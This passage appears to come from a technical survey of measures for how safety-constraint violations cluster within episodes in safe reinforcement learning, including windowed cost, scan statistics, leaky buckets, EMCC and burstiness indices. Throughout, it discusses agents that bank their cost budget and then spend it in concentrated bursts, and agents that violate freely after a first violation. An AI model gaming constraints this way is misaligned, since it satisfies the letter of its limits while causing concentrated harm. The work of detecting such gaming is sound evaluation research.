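Only window CVaR responds to timing within the episode, because it sums the costs of neighboring steps before sorting, which preserves some information about their order. But it doesn't distinguish among LATE BURST, EARLY BURST, and SINGLE SEVERE STEP. Training constraints can also apply to stretches of steps. *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows a separate cost limit for each of several segments of an episode.

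Step CVaR and episode CVaR can also disagree about which of two agents is riskier. Tetteh and Fleming's example policy incurs a cost of 100 in each of ten episodes and no cost in the other 90. If episodes last 1,000 steps and each violation costs 1, a policy that commits exactly ten violations in every episode has the same mean episode cost, 10. At the 10% level, episode CVaR is 100 for the first policy and 10 for the second.

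Step CVaR depends on how the evaluator combines the episodes. Both policies have 1,000 violations in 100,000 steps, so if we pool all the steps, the CVaR of the worst 1% is 1 for each. If we instead calculate step CVaR within each episode and average the results, the regular policy scores 1 and the erratic policy scores 0.1, because 90 of its episodes contribute zero. Averaging makes the erratic policy look ten times safer, even though it exceeds a budget of 25 in a tenth of its episodes and the regular policy never does.

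Xia and Glynn take the CVaR of the cost at each time step across all possible runs, then average over time. Their theory covers processes that settle into a steady state, where the result matches the step CVaR of one very long run. The two can differ widely in an episode with a beginning and an end. An agent that repeats LATE BURST exactly has no variation across runs, so its average over time is the mean step cost, 0.025. For an agent that produces RANDOM, each step has a 2.5% chance of being a violation, so the CVaR of the worst 1% is 1 at every step. In short episodes, this version mostly measures how unpredictable the timing of violations is from one run to the next. An agent that reliably saves its budget for a burst at step 801 would get the lowest score that a mean cost of 0.025 allows.

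### Training against the largest step cost

Some training methods also target severe single steps. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, point out that low-cost steps can offset a very high-cost one in a cumulative constraint. They instead sum the amount by which each step's cost exceeds a threshold, counting steps below it as zero. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, use the same sum for costs that depend on both the agent's situation and its action. With a threshold of 1, the sum would be 24 for SINGLE SEVERE STEP and 0 for each of the other five episodes. This sum also doesn't depend on the order of the steps.

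A different approach limits the largest step cost directly. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (SCPO), by Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), starts with a limit on the cost of every step. Treating each step as a separate constraint makes the computation grow almost with the cube of the episode's length, so SCPO limits the expected maximum step cost over the episode instead. This maximum is harder to handle because standard reinforcement learning theory deals with sums.

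They overcome it by adding a number M to what the agent observes. M is the largest step cost so far. Each step contributes an increment

D = max(c − M, 0)

and M then rises by D. If the first four steps cost 2, 1, 5 and 3, the increments are 2, 0, 3 and 0, which add up to the maximum of 5. The sum of the increments always equals the largest step cost, so the training algorithm can treat D as an ordinary cost and limit its expected total.

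With costs of 0 or 1, only the first violation in an episode raises the maximum. In LATE BURST, step 801 adds 1 and the next 24 violations add nothing. The expected maximum is therefore the probability that an episode contains a violation. A limit of 0.1 would allow any number of violations in one episode out of ten.

Because the policy observes M, it could in principle learn to be careful until its first violation and then violate freely. The resulting burst would depend on an earlier violation rather than on unused budget, so it would not be banking, but it would score about the same on a measure of clustering. Zhao and colleagues set the limit to zero in their experiments, which leaves little opportunity for this behavior, and they don't report any sign of it.

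The running maximum also makes training harder. It stops increasing after the worst step, so most of the cost predictor's training examples are zeros. SCPO discards enough of them to leave equal numbers of zero and nonzero examples. Without this correction, a simulated drone ended training with lower reward and failed to bring its cost close to zero.

The experiments compared SCPO with an unconstrained algorithm and seven safe ones, on tasks where simulated robots had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. SCPO brought mean episode cost close to zero on most of the tasks shown, and the other methods generally did not. The comparison uses mean episode cost and cost rate, so it is indirect evidence about severe steps. The paper plots the largest step cost only for SCPO, on two tasks. On a humanoid robot task, SCPO had the lowest cost rate but a higher episode cost than several competitors,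 because it took longer, more cautious routes.

A limit on the expected maximum step cost still permits rare, very large costs. If an agent's largest step cost is 100 in one episode out of a hundred and 0 in the rest, its expected maximum is 1, the same as for an agent whose largest step cost is always 1. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore limits the mean of the maximum plus k times its variance. With k = 1, this sum is 100 for the first agent and 1 for the second. If step costs can only be 0 or 1, the probability of at least one violation in an episode determines both the mean and the variance, so the variance term just makes the limit on that probability stricter.

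*MDPO* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reuses the running maximum to train simulated robot hands and adds a conventional limit on total cost, so violations after the first also count. The two limits together still don't restrict timing, since LATE BURST and EVEN both satisfy a total limit of 25 and a step limit of 1. *MDPO* starts from a limit on the expected cost at each step and replaces it with a limit on the expected maximum, which can be much stricter. In RANDOM, for example, the expected cost is 0.025 at every step, but the largest step cost is always 1.

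Limiting the peak creates a problem for Lagrangian algorithms, which adjust a penalty on cost until the constraint holds. For total cost, under mild conditions, the penalized problem with the right penalty has the same optimal value as the constrained problem. Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this can fail for peak cost, even with only two states, because expected total cost is proportional to how often the policy visits each situation and takes each action there, while the peak is not. At each update, their algorithm works on either the peak or the reward, depending on how the estimated peak's excess over its limit compares with a scaled-down measure of reward.

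Their peak estimate can also be discounted, which has the same drawback as discounting total cost. If γ = 0.99, the estimate at the start of SINGLE SEVERE STEP is about 0.008, although the peak is 25, because discounting shrinks the peak by 1% for each of the 800 clean steps before it. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues note that finite episodes can use γ = 1, which removes the effect. Their algorithm also checks the estimate at every state in its sample, so it could still register the peak when the agent reaches that step.

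Two other recent methods, from *Safe Score Matching* (2026) and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), require the constraint to hold at every step. They give the agent no allowance to save for later steps.

### Where these statistics are useful

The largest step cost and step CVaR are informative when violations vary in size. Vignola and colleagues' race car loses more kinetic energy in a violent collision than in a light scrape. A purchasing agent with a budget of 25 dollars can make 25 small unauthorized purchases or a single large one. If the agent saves its budget and then spends it all at once, the episode will look like SINGLE SEVERE STEP. A statistic based on the gaps between violations would miss this because there is only one violation.

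For this purpose, reporting the largest step cost as a share of the budget works better than reporting it as a ratio to the mean. The share is 100% for SINGLE SEVERE STEP and 4% for the other five episodes. It doesn't grow when the episode has more clean steps, and it is zero for an episode without violations.

Step CVaR adds information when an episode may contain more than one severe act. Suppose one episode has 20 violations of cost 1 and one of cost 5, while another has five violations of cost 5. Both have a total cost of 25, a largest step cost of 5 and a peak-to-average ratio of 200, but the CVaR of the worst 1% of steps is 1.4 in the first and 2.5 in the second. SINGLE SEVERE STEP also has a CVaR of 2.5, so an evaluator needs the largest step cost as well. The largest step cost in particular can depend on one rare event, which affects how many episodes an evaluation needs.

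The results also depend on what counts as a step. A language-model agent that deletes 25 files with one command produces SINGLE SEVERE STEP, while an agent that deletes them with 25 consecutive commands produces LATE BURST. The damage is the same, but the largest step cost is 25 in the first case and 1 in the second. When agents can bundle actions, an evaluator should also look at windowed cost.

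Even with graded costs, a high peak doesn't show that the agent saved up slack for it. If we moved the severe step from 801 to 1, the ratio would still be 1,000 and the per-step CVaR at every level would stay the same, but the agent would have had no time to save slack. An evaluator can record the running slack just before the costliest step, which is 20 if that step is 801 and 0 if it is step 1. High slack is consistent with banking, but a late hazard would produce it too.

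## Maximum windowed cost and longest run of violations

Agents can bundle violations into one step or spread them over several in a row. Adding up the costs of neighboring steps gives both patterns a similar score. Maximum windowed cost is the largest cost in any stretch of w consecutive steps:

M(w) = max over t of [c(t − w + 1) + … + c(t)]

An evaluator can compute the maximum windowed cost in one pass through the episode. The evaluator keeps a running sum, adds the cost of each new step, subtracts the cost of the step that drops out of the window, and records the largest sum. With w = 1 the result is the largest step cost, and with w = T it is the total cost.

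The longest run of violations is even simpler to compute. A counter goes up by one at each violation and resets to zero at each step without one, and the statistic is the counter's highest value.

| Episode | M(5) | M(50) | M(250) | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVEN | 1 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| RANDOM | usually 2 | usually 3 to 5 | about 10 | usually 1 or 2 |
| LATE BURST | 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| EARLY BURST | 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
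| HAZARD VISITS | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| SINGLE SEVERE STEP | 25 | 25 | 25 | 1 |

With a window of 50 steps, the maximum windowed cost is 25 for the three episodes with concentrated cost and far lower for the others. Neither statistic distinguishes LATE BURST from EARLY BURST, because neither measures how much slack the agent had when the burst began.

The longest run is easy to explain, but it ignores the size of a violation, so it gives the same value for SINGLE SEVERE STEP and EVEN. A single clean step also ends a run. If an agent violates at every other step from 801 to 849, it commits 25 violations within 49 steps, but its longest run is 1. An evaluator can fix this by treating violations as one run when no more than a few clean steps separate them. Maximum windowed cost doesn't need this fix, since M(50) is still 25.

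Both statistics also depend on how long a step lasts. If a robot's controller records twice as many steps per second, the same second of speeding produces a run twice as long. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring in physical time. It tracks a simulated patient's blood lactate and reports the total time at or above a threshold of 4.0 mmol/L, the peak, and the area between the curve and the threshold. These measures ignore order, so ten consecutive hours above the threshold count the same as ten separate hours at the same levels. The longest unbroken stretch would be easy to add, since the benchmark already has the whole curve.

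### Comparison with random placement

To interpret M(50), the evaluator needs to know how high it would be by chance. The most direct way to find out is to shuffle the episode's steps many times, say 999, and recompute M(50) after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of all 1,000 arrangements, including the original, whose M(50) is at least as high as the original's. A low p-value means that random placement rarely produces a cluster this dense.

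LATE BURST gets a p-value of 0.001, the lowest that 999 shuffles allow, because almost no shuffle puts all 25 violations into one window. HAZARD VISITS gets about 0.33. SINGLE SEVERE STEP gets 1, because its M(50) is 25 wherever the severe step lands. The p-value tests only whether the timing is unusual, not how severe the step is, so an evaluator should report the raw M(50) as well.

When every violation costs 1, M(w) is a scan statistic. Statisticians use it to judge whether a cluster of events needs an explanation, as *Approximation for the distribution of extremes of one dependent stationary sequences* (2012) describes, and its applications range from astronomy to epidemiology. *Corrected Discrete Approximations for the Conditional and Unconditional Distributions* (2016) distinguishes two versions of the problem. In one, the number of events is fixed, as in RANDOM, and in the other it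 varies by chance.

For rare clusters, an evaluator can use a union bound to calculate a useful upper limit on their probability by hand. If 25 violations are placed at random in 1,000 steps, a given 50-step window contains 1.25 violations on average, and the chance that it contains eight or more is about 0.0000125. The episode has 951 such windows, so the probability that at least one contains eight or more is no higher than the sum of their individual probabilities, which is 1.2%.

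The bound is too generous, because overlapping windows count the same cluster many times. We can tighten it by looking only at windows that begin with a violation, since every cluster has a first member. Only the first 18 violations have at least seven more after them. For each of those 18, the chance that the seventh violation after it comes within 49 steps is about 0.00011. The bound then falls to 0.2%. The same calculation gives the limits for six and seven violations:

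| Violations in some 50-step window | Probability under random placement |
|---|---|
| 5 or more | about 1 in 3 |
| 6 or more | at most 12% |
| 7 or more | at most 1.7% |
| 8 or more | at most 0.2% |

For five or more, the tighter bound is 63%, which is too loose to be useful. Exact formulas exist for only a few cases, so practitioners rely on approximations. The best known is by the statistician Joseph Naus. As *Peak finding through Scan Statistics* explains, his 1982 formula starts from two probabilities that can be worked out exactly, the chance of no cluster in a stretch two windows long (Q₂) and in a stretch three windows long (Q₃). It then assumes that each further window lowers the chance by the same factor:

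P(no cluster in L windows) ≈ Q₂ · (Q₃/Q₂)^(L−2)

Suppose violations arrive at random, with an average of 25 per episode. For clusters of five within 50 steps, Q₂ is 0.962 and Q₃ is 0.935. With L = 20, the formula gives a 58% chance of no cluster, so the chance of at least one is 42%. If every episode has exactly 25 violations, the chance is lower, about a third, because no episode can have an unusually large number.

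These calculations all assume that every step is equally likely to be a violation, which is false when the dangerous part of a task comes late. *Peak finding through Scan Statistics* describes how to handle an uneven background by narrowing the window where more events are expected, so that it always covers the same expected number. To use this method, an evaluator would need to estimate how dangerous each part of the task is, for example from the violations of an agent that doesn't know its budget.

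The evaluator can also allow for hazards that last several steps by shuffling whole runs instead of single steps. HAZARD VISITS then gets a p-value of 1, because 5 is the lowest M(50) its five runs could produce. Its violations cluster only within runs. LATE BURST also gets a p-value of 1, because its burst is a single run that moves as a block. Shuffling runs can therefore show that a hazard's duration explains the clustering, but it can't show whether a single long run was avoidable.

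### Choosing the window length

If violations are placed at random, five within 50 steps are unremarkable, but five in a row are extremely unlikely. The chance that five given steps are all violations is about 6.4 in a billion, and such a run could start at 996 places in an episode, so the probability of at least one is at most about 6 in a million. HAZARD VISITS contains five such runs. Its clustering is clear with a window of w = 5 steps but looks like chance with w = 50.

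A short window can't separate long runs of violations from short ones. M(5) is 5 for HAZARD VISITS and for both bursts, because five steps can't contain more than five violations of cost 1. The window has to be longer than five steps to separate a burst of 25 from a run of five, and well under 50 steps to separate HAZARD VISITS from RANDOM.

The best window length is one that matters in the application, such as the time a motor needs to cool or a reviewer needs to respond. The standard theory assumes that the evaluator chooses the length before looking at the data. *Analysis of cosmic ray data* points out that someone searching for bursts of events can't always choose it in advance.

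Trying several window lengths and reporting only the most striking result makes false alarms more likely. If ten lengths gave independent results, at least one p-value would fall below 5% in about 40% of episodes with randomly placed violations. The real figure is lower because similar lengths give similar results. To correct for this, the evaluator can divide the threshold by the number of lengths tried. The p-value for HAZARD VISITS at w = 5 would still be well below the corrected threshold. A less conservative correction reuses the shuffles. The evaluator finds each shuffled episode's lowest p-value across all lengths and checks how often it is at least as low as the original episode's lowest p-value.

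Few papers on safe reinforcement learning report a windowed maximum. One that does is *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026), a separate paper from the one on the budget controller. It studies a simulated car that merges into traffic whose density and behavior keep changing. It reports PeakRisk, the highest share of violations in any 1,000 consecutive steps of a 20,000-step training run. When the traffic is about to change faster than the agent can adapt, the method can add a penalty to the reward, block risky actions, or do both.

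| Variant | Violation rate in the 1,000 steps after a change | PeakRisk |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.069 | 0.084 |
| Penalty only | 0.056 | 0.042 |
| Blocking only | 0.051 | 0.034 |
| Both | 0.044 | 0.054 |

These are averages over ten training runs. Using both mechanisms gave the lowest rate after a change, but blocking alone gave the lowest peak, so the windowed maximum appears to change the ranking. The evidence is weak because the 95% intervals for the two peaks overlap and the numbers conflict with the definitions. For two of the variants, the average over 1,000-step windows is higher than the maximum over those windows, which is impossible if both are computed from the same runs. Either the columns come from different data or one of them doesn't follow its published formula.

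### The leaky bucket

Network engineers have a way to look at all window lengths at once. They imagine a bucket with a hole in it. Each violation pours its cost into the bucket, which drains at a steady rate r but can't go below empty. If Q(t) is the level after step t, then

Q(t) = max(0, Q(t − 1) + c(t) − r), starting from Q(0) = 0

The natural drain rate for an agent is the rate that uses the budget evenly, d/T, which is 0.025 for the six episodes. The statistic is the highest level the bucket reaches. It equals the largest amount by which the cost of any window, of any length, exceeds r times that length. Everything poured in between the last time the bucket was empty and the moment its level is highest has either drained away or is still there, so the highest level is the cost of that window minus r times its length. No other window can have a larger excess, because the bucket's level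 at the end of any window is at least that window's excess.

If B is the highest level, the total cost in any window of w steps is at most B + r·w. This form of limit comes from the study of network traffic. *On Bounds on Cumulative Teletraffic Using Min-Plus Convolution* (Borys, 2012) traces it to two papers that R. L. Cruz published in 1991. Those papers led to network calculus, a theory that derives guarantees about delays and queues from such limits.

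| Episode | Highest level, r = 0.025 | Highest level, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| EVEN | 0.975 | 0.5 |
| RANDOM | typically about 5 | usually 0.5 or 1 |
| LATE BURST | 24.375 | 12.5 |
| EARLY BURST | 24.375 | 12.5 |
| HAZARD VISITS | 4.875 | 2.5 |
| SINGLE SEVERE STEP | 24.975 | 24.5 |

At the even rate, HAZARD VISITS is no higher than a typical draw of RANDOM, because a slow drain lets clusters build up over hundreds of steps. A faster drain empties the bucket between violations unless they are very close together, so at a rate of 0.5 HAZARD VISITS stands out from RANDOM again. The bucket removes the need to choose a window length, but the drain rate still determines which patterns stand out. Sometimes the application determines the rate. For example, if a human reviewer needs 20 steps to reverse each violation, a drain of 0.05 makes the bucket's level track the repair backlog.

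Luangsomboon, Fazel and colleagues (2024), in *On the Burstiness of Distributed Machine Learning Traffic*, vary both the window length and the drain rate. They argue that a single peak-to-average ratio hides the time scale of the peak, so they compute a ratio for each window length by dividing the highest traffic in any window of that length by the average for that length. For LATE BURST, this ratio is 40 for windows of up to 25 steps and 20 for windows of 50. For HAZARD VISITS, it is 40 for windows of up to five steps but only 4 for windows of 50.

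One test of the measures used almost six minutes of data center traffic with one large spike, and a copy with the spike replaced by 0.7 seconds of ordinary traffic. In the original, the backlog was noticeable even when the link could carry twenty times the average traffic. In the copy, it was noticeable only when the link had little spare capacity. A fast drain thus revealed a single burst that had almost no effect on the average. An evaluator looking for LATE BURST in a long episode faces the same problem.

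At the even drain rate, the bucket's level is the amount by which running slack has fallen from its highest point so far. This drop is 24.375 in both LATE BURST and EARLY BURST, although the agent had saved any budget beforehand only in LATE BURST. An evaluator who suspects budget banking therefore also needs to know how high the slack was before the drop.

### Longest runs during training

The closest published relative of the longest run in safe reinforcement learning is expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), which Eckel and colleagues introduced to measure how dangerously an agent explores during training. Training alternates between collecting episodes and updating the policy. The episodes collected between two updates are a rollout. For each rollout, Eckel and colleagues divide the longest run in every episode by the episode's length and keep the largest result:

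MCC = max over episodes in the rollout of (longest run / episode length)

EMCC = average of MCC over rollouts

They calculate EMCC separately for each third of training and average only the highest 10% of the MCC values, so it is a form of CVaR. If every rollout were the same example episode, EMCC would be 0.025 for LATE BURST and EARLY BURST, 0.005 for HAZARD VISITS, and 0.001 for EVEN and SINGLE SEVERE STEP.

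Eckel and colleagues trained five algorithms on each of seven tasks, with three random seeds. Four of the tasks are levels of Circle2D, a small test they designed, in which an agent has 50 steps to get as close as possible to the center of a forbidden circle. A corridor cut into the circle leads to the best permitted position, and the higher levels add dead ends. The other three tasks are from Safety-Gymnasium. Two of the algorithms, TRPO-Lag and CPO, are on-policy, which means they learn only from episodes produced by the current policy. The other three, SAC-Lag, SAC-LB and WCSAC, are off-policy and reuse older experience.

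The clearest result comes from the hardest level, Circle2D-3. CPO and WCSAC had the same cost rate over the whole of training, 0.11, but very different runs:

| Circle2D-3 | CPO | WCSAC |
|---|---|---|
| Cost rate, all of training | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| EMCC, first third | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| EMCC, middle third | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| EMCC, last third | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Mean episode cost after training (limit 5) | 8.28 | 0.01 |

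In a 50-step episode, a score of 0.20 means ten violations in a row, and 0.50 means 25. The two algorithms had the same number of violations per step, but WCSAC's worst episodes had much longer runs of them.

EMCC takes its maximum over each rollout, which makes comparisons between on-policy and off-policy algorithms unreliable. In Circle2D, the on-policy algorithms collected ten episodes per rollout and the off-policy algorithms collected one. A third of training is about 6,700 episodes. For an off-policy algorithm, that is 6,700 rollouts, and EMCC averages the longest run from each of the worst 670. For an on-policy algorithm, it is 670 rollouts, and EMCC averages the longest run from each of the worst 67. EMCC therefore describes roughly the worst 10% of episodes for off-policy algorithms and the worst 1% for on-policy algorithms.

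The number of episodes per rollout can change EMCC a lot, even when the agent behaves the same way. Suppose that one episode in a hundred has a run of violations covering 40% of its length and the other episodes have no violations. EMCC is then 0.04 with one episode per rollout, 0.38 with ten, and 0.40 with twenty.

This casts doubt on a result for SafetyPointCircle1, a Safety-Gymnasium task. In the last third of training, TRPO-Lag scored 0.58 and SAC-Lag 0.21, and Eckel and colleagues conclude that SAC-Lag explored more safely despite its higher cost rate. But TRPO-Lag's score used the maximum of 20 episodes and SAC-Lag's used only one, so the difference may come partly or entirely from the calculation. The result for Circle2D-3 doesn't have this problem, because CPO scored lower than WCSAC even though the calculation raises CPO's score relative to WCSAC's.

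Comparisons within a group are fair in this respect. On SafetyPointCircle1, the three off-policy algorithms ranked in opposite orders on cost rate and EMCC. SAC-Lag had the highest cost rate (0.33) and the lowest EMCC in the last third (0.21), while WCSAC had the lowest cost rate (0.18) and the highest EMCC (0.64). This is the study's best evidence that the amount of violation and the length of runs are separate properties. It is still preliminary, because there were only three seeds and no reported spread for these scores.

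An unsafe algorithm can have a low EMCC. On three levels of Circle2D, TRPO-Lag learned to cross the forbidden region by the shortest path. Each crossing took only about nine steps, so its scores late in training were low, around 0.2, but every crossing exceeded the limit of 5. CPO's final policy also broke the limit on Circle2D-3, while WCSAC's incurred almost no cost. EMCC measures behavior during training, so an evaluator of a finished agent should instead compute the longest run of violations in each test episode and report the distribution.

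Eckel and colleagues divide by episode length so that an agent can't look safe by ending its episodes early, as TRPO-Lag did at first on a hopping-robot task. But this gives five violations in a row in a six-step episode a score of 0.83, and 25 in a row in a 1,000-step episode only 0.025. If harm depends on how long the agent stays in a dangerous state, the number of steps in the run is the better measure.

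No later study appears to have used EMCC. *CSPO* (2026) also measures how long violations last, but in epochs (rounds of training). Its "time to safety" is the number of epochs between mean episode cost rising above the limit and returning to the limit or below. This can show that an algorithm recovers slowly from unsafe updates, but it can't detect a burst within an episode. An agent that repeated LATE BURST in every episode would count as safe throughout, because its mean cost would be exactly at the limit of 25.

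### Limits on windowed cost

A windowed cost can also serve as a constraint. Limiting an agent to a cost of at most 5 in any 50 consecutive steps rules out LATE BURST and EARLY BURST but allows EVEN and HAZARD VISITS.

Computer scientists have studied such limits for systems that run indefinitely. Bordais, Guha and Raskin (2019), in *Expected Window Mean-Payoff*, note that a long-run average does not measure local stability, since it can converge to an acceptable value even when arbitrarily long stretches are far from it. Their condition, restated in terms of cost, requires that the average cost, measured from any step onward, fall to a threshold within a set number of steps. With a threshold of 0.025, EVEN needs 40 steps, HAZARD VISITS 200 and EARLY BURST 1,000. LATE BURST and SINGLE SEVERE STEP end before their averages fall to the threshold. The leaky bucket takes these same numbers of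 steps to empty after it starts to fill.

Adding such a condition need not reduce performance much. Bordais and colleagues cite a result that, in games against an adversary, a player who can guarantee some long-run average can eventually guarantee almost the same average within every window, if the window is long enough. Finding the best strategy can take a lot of computation, though. If the condition only has to hold eventually, computing time grows only polynomially with problem size and window length. If it has to hold from the first step, their algorithm's running time grows exponentially with window length, and they prove that no algorithm can avoid this kind of difficulty unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. An evaluator of finite episodes would usually want the condition to hold from the first step, because a condition that only has to hold eventually would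 not detect EARLY BURST.

*Linear Bandits under Exact Sliding-Window Constraints* (Hosseini, Abbasi-Yadkori and Vakili, 2026) studies a learner that must satisfy a limit in every window while it learns which actions give the most reward. In one experiment, the learner sent each question to one of several language models, with a combined price limit of 0.40 for any five consecutive questions. Over 5,000 questions, the two methods that enforced the limit never broke it. A method without the limit and a Lagrangian-style method that only penalized violations each broke it about 68 times on average. Answer quality was between 0.777 and 0.780 for all four methods, a difference within the margin of error.

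The penalty did little better in a second experiment, on video recommendations with a limit on repetition, where it reduced violations only from about 4,240 to 4,160 over 5,000 rounds. However, these learners could check whether an action would break the limit before taking it, which a robot that may slip or meet an unexpected obstacle can't do with certainty.

A window limit still lets an agent burst once per window. With a limit of 5 in any 50 steps and a total budget of 25, an agent could commit no violations for 750 steps and then violate five times in a row starting at each of steps 751, 801, 851, 901 and 951. Its slack reaches 18.75 before the first run, so if the agent acts because of that slack, it is still banking its budget. M(50) is 5, the same as for HAZARD VISITS, but the leaky bucket rises to about 19.9 compared with 4.9, because it has little time to drain between runs.

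Hosseini and colleagues prove a theorem that partly answers the objection. Under certain conditions, if the episode divides evenly into windows, no pattern of actions earns more than repeating one well-chosen action, so a burst of violations in every window gains nothing. One condition is that any blend of two available actions is also available, which isn't true when a violation either happens or doesn't. Another is that rotating the order of actions within a window doesn't affect whether the sequence is permitted. A third is that the reward for an action doesn't depend on earlier ones. This last condition fails for a robot that has to cross five forbidden steps to use a shortcut. It gets nothing for crossing only one, so it has a reason to bunch its violations.

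Even if the agent bursts once per window, the limit may prevent the harm. The overheating motor that LATE BURST destroys would survive the same 25 violations if they were split into five runs 50 steps apart. Its temperature would peak at 4.9 degrees above normal, about half the rise that makes it fail.

To also limit how much unused allowance an agent can save up, a designer can reverse the leaky bucket and use it to hold the allowance. *TCP Slice* (2023) describes this for network traffic, where tokens enter a bucket at a steady rate until it is full and each packet must take one to pass. If each violation took a token, a bucket that starts full, holds 5 tokens and gains 0.02 per step would allow at most 5 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 25 violations in a 1,000-step episode. After 750 clean steps, the agent would have 5 tokens. It could make the first run of five violations, but by step 801 it would have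 only one token for the next run.

A token bucket also allows bursts. *Trade-off between accuracy and tractability of network calculus in FIFO networks* (2020) notes that the size of the bucket is the largest amount that can arrive all at once. The designer therefore has to choose a size that the application can withstand, and the agent could use that much every 250 steps, the time the bucket takes to refill. A token bucket is also easier to train with than an exact window limit, because it adds only one number to what the agent has to observe. Whether an action breaks a 50-step limit depends on the previous 49 steps, and with only two possible actions there are about 560 trillion such histories.

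## Burstiness indices based on gaps and counts

Maximum windowed cost depends on the window length, and the leaky bucket depends on its drain rate. Researchers who study earthquakes, emails or nerve cells often summarize a whole record of events with a burstiness index instead. Some indices use the gaps between events, and others use the number of events in equal stretches of time. Most detect clusters that recur during an episode, but the best-known index can miss a single concentrated burst, which is the pattern that matters most to an evaluator looking for budget banking.

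### The burstiness parameter

A gap is the number of steps from one violation to the next, so 25 violations have 24 gaps between them. Goh and Barabási (2008), in *Burstiness and memory in complex systems*, define a burstiness parameter from the mean m and the standard deviation s of the gaps:

B = (s − m)/(s + m)

If all gaps are equal, s is zero and B is −1. If events occur at random at a constant rate (a Poisson process), the standard deviation of the gaps equals their mean, so B is 0. When most gaps are short and a few are very long, s is much larger than m and B approaches 1. Goh and Barabási found a B of −0.69 for the heartbeats of healthy people and about 0 for the spacing of a letter in *David Copperfield*. *Measuring and Modeling Bursty Human Phenomena* (Karsai and Jo, 2024) reports 0.91 for one of the most active editors of the English Wikipedia, who made about 1.1 million edits.

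HAZARD VISITS has 20 gaps of one step and four of 196. Their mean is 33.5 and their standard deviation is 72.7, so B is 0.37. For RANDOM, B averages slightly below 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the clustering in HAZARD VISITS is clearly detectable with B.

LATE BURST has 24 gaps of one step each. Because they are all equal, B is −1, the score for perfect regularity, even though this is the most concentrated episode. EVEN, whose gaps are all 40 steps, gets the same score. B depends only on the gaps' lengths relative to one another, and the 800 clean steps before the burst don't count as a gap because they don't lie between two violations.

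Multiplying every gap by the same number leaves B unchanged. For Goh and Barabási this is partly an advantage, because it lets them compare people who send dozens of emails a day with people who send one or two. But an evaluator of agents needs to distinguish a violation at every step from one at every fortieth step, which B cannot do.

Moving a single violation can also change B greatly in such cases. If the last of the 25 violations in LATE BURST moved from step 825 to step 400, there would be one gap of 401 steps and 23 gaps of one step, and B would rise from −1 to 0.64.

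### The clean stretches at either end

One repair is to count the clean stretches before the first violation and after the last one as gaps. To treat both ends alike, we can measure the first stretch from an imaginary step 0 and the last to an imaginary step 1,001. LATE BURST then has two more gaps, of 801 and 176 steps, and B rises to 0.60.

| Episode | B, without end stretches | B, with end stretches | Corrected for few events, with end stretches |
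|---|---|---|---|
| EVEN | −1 | −0.67 | −0.71 |
| RANDOM | slightly below 0 | slightly below 0 | about 0 |
| HAZARD VISITS | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| LATE BURST | −1 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| EARLY BURST | −1 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| SINGLE SEVERE STEP | undefined | −0.25 | 0.05 |

The end stretches aren't true gaps, though. No violation happened at step 0, and we can't know how long the agent would have gone without another violation if the episode had continued. EVEN loses its perfect score of −1 only because its last violation falls on the final step, which leaves an end stretch of 1.

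The position of a burst also affects the score. EARLY BURST scores higher than LATE BURST because it is at the very edge of the episode. A burst in the last 25 steps would also score 0.66, while one in the middle would score 0.54.

In *Measuring burstiness for finite event sequences*, Kim and Jo (2016) consider two ways to handle the ends of the record. In their main version, they join the last stretch to the first, as if the record were a circle. LATE BURST and EARLY BURST then both have one gap of 976 steps and 24 gaps of one step, so B is 0.65 for both and no longer depends on the position of the burst. In an appendix, they count the two stretches separately, as in the table. They leave the case without end stretches for future work, although many definitions of B, including the one in Karsai and Jo's review, use only the gaps between events. An evaluator who publishes B should therefore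 state how the calculation treats the ends.

### Correcting for few events

Even with end stretches, B can't reach 1 in a short record. Suppose there are n gaps with a total length of L. Their standard deviation is largest when one gap has the whole length and the others are zero. The mean is then L/n and the variance is L²/n − L²/n², so s/m equals √(n − 1). The highest possible B is

(√(n − 1) − 1)/(√(n − 1) + 1)

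With 26 gaps, B can't exceed 0.67, so LATE BURST's 0.60 is close to the maximum for 25 violations. Five violations have six gaps if we count the gaps at both ends, and their B can't exceed 0.38 however tightly they cluster. Comparing B between an agent with many violations and an agent with few would therefore be misleading.

Kim and Jo correct for this by rescaling. They look for a formula of the same general form as B that gives −1 for regular events, 0 for random ones and 1 for the most extreme burst. With r = s/m, their result is

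A = (√(n + 1)·r − √(n − 1)) / ((√(n + 1) − 2)·r + √(n − 1))

n is the number of gaps. For 25 violations, it is 25 if the gaps before the first violation and after the last are joined into one, and 26 if they count separately. For LATE BURST with separate end gaps, r is 4.06 and A is 0.89. Kim and Jo tried the formula on about 5.5 million Twitter accounts and found that B had a visible ceiling for accounts with few tweets, while A did not.

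They also derive a version that accounts for the shortest gap in the record. This suits agents, because two violations can't be less than one step apart. With joined ends, both bursts score exactly 1 on this version, since 25 violations can't be any closer together.

The correction changes the scale but doesn't remove the noise. If the violations fall at random, A has a standard deviation of about 0.1 with 25 violations and about 0.25 with five. The correction also doesn't help an evaluator who leaves out the end stretches, because r is then zero for LATE BURST and A is −1.

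### The order of the gaps

B depends on the lengths of the gaps but not on their order. Goh and Barabási therefore add a memory coefficient M, the correlation between the lengths of consecutive gaps. M is positive when short gaps tend to follow short ones and long gaps long ones, and negative when short and long gaps tend to alternate.

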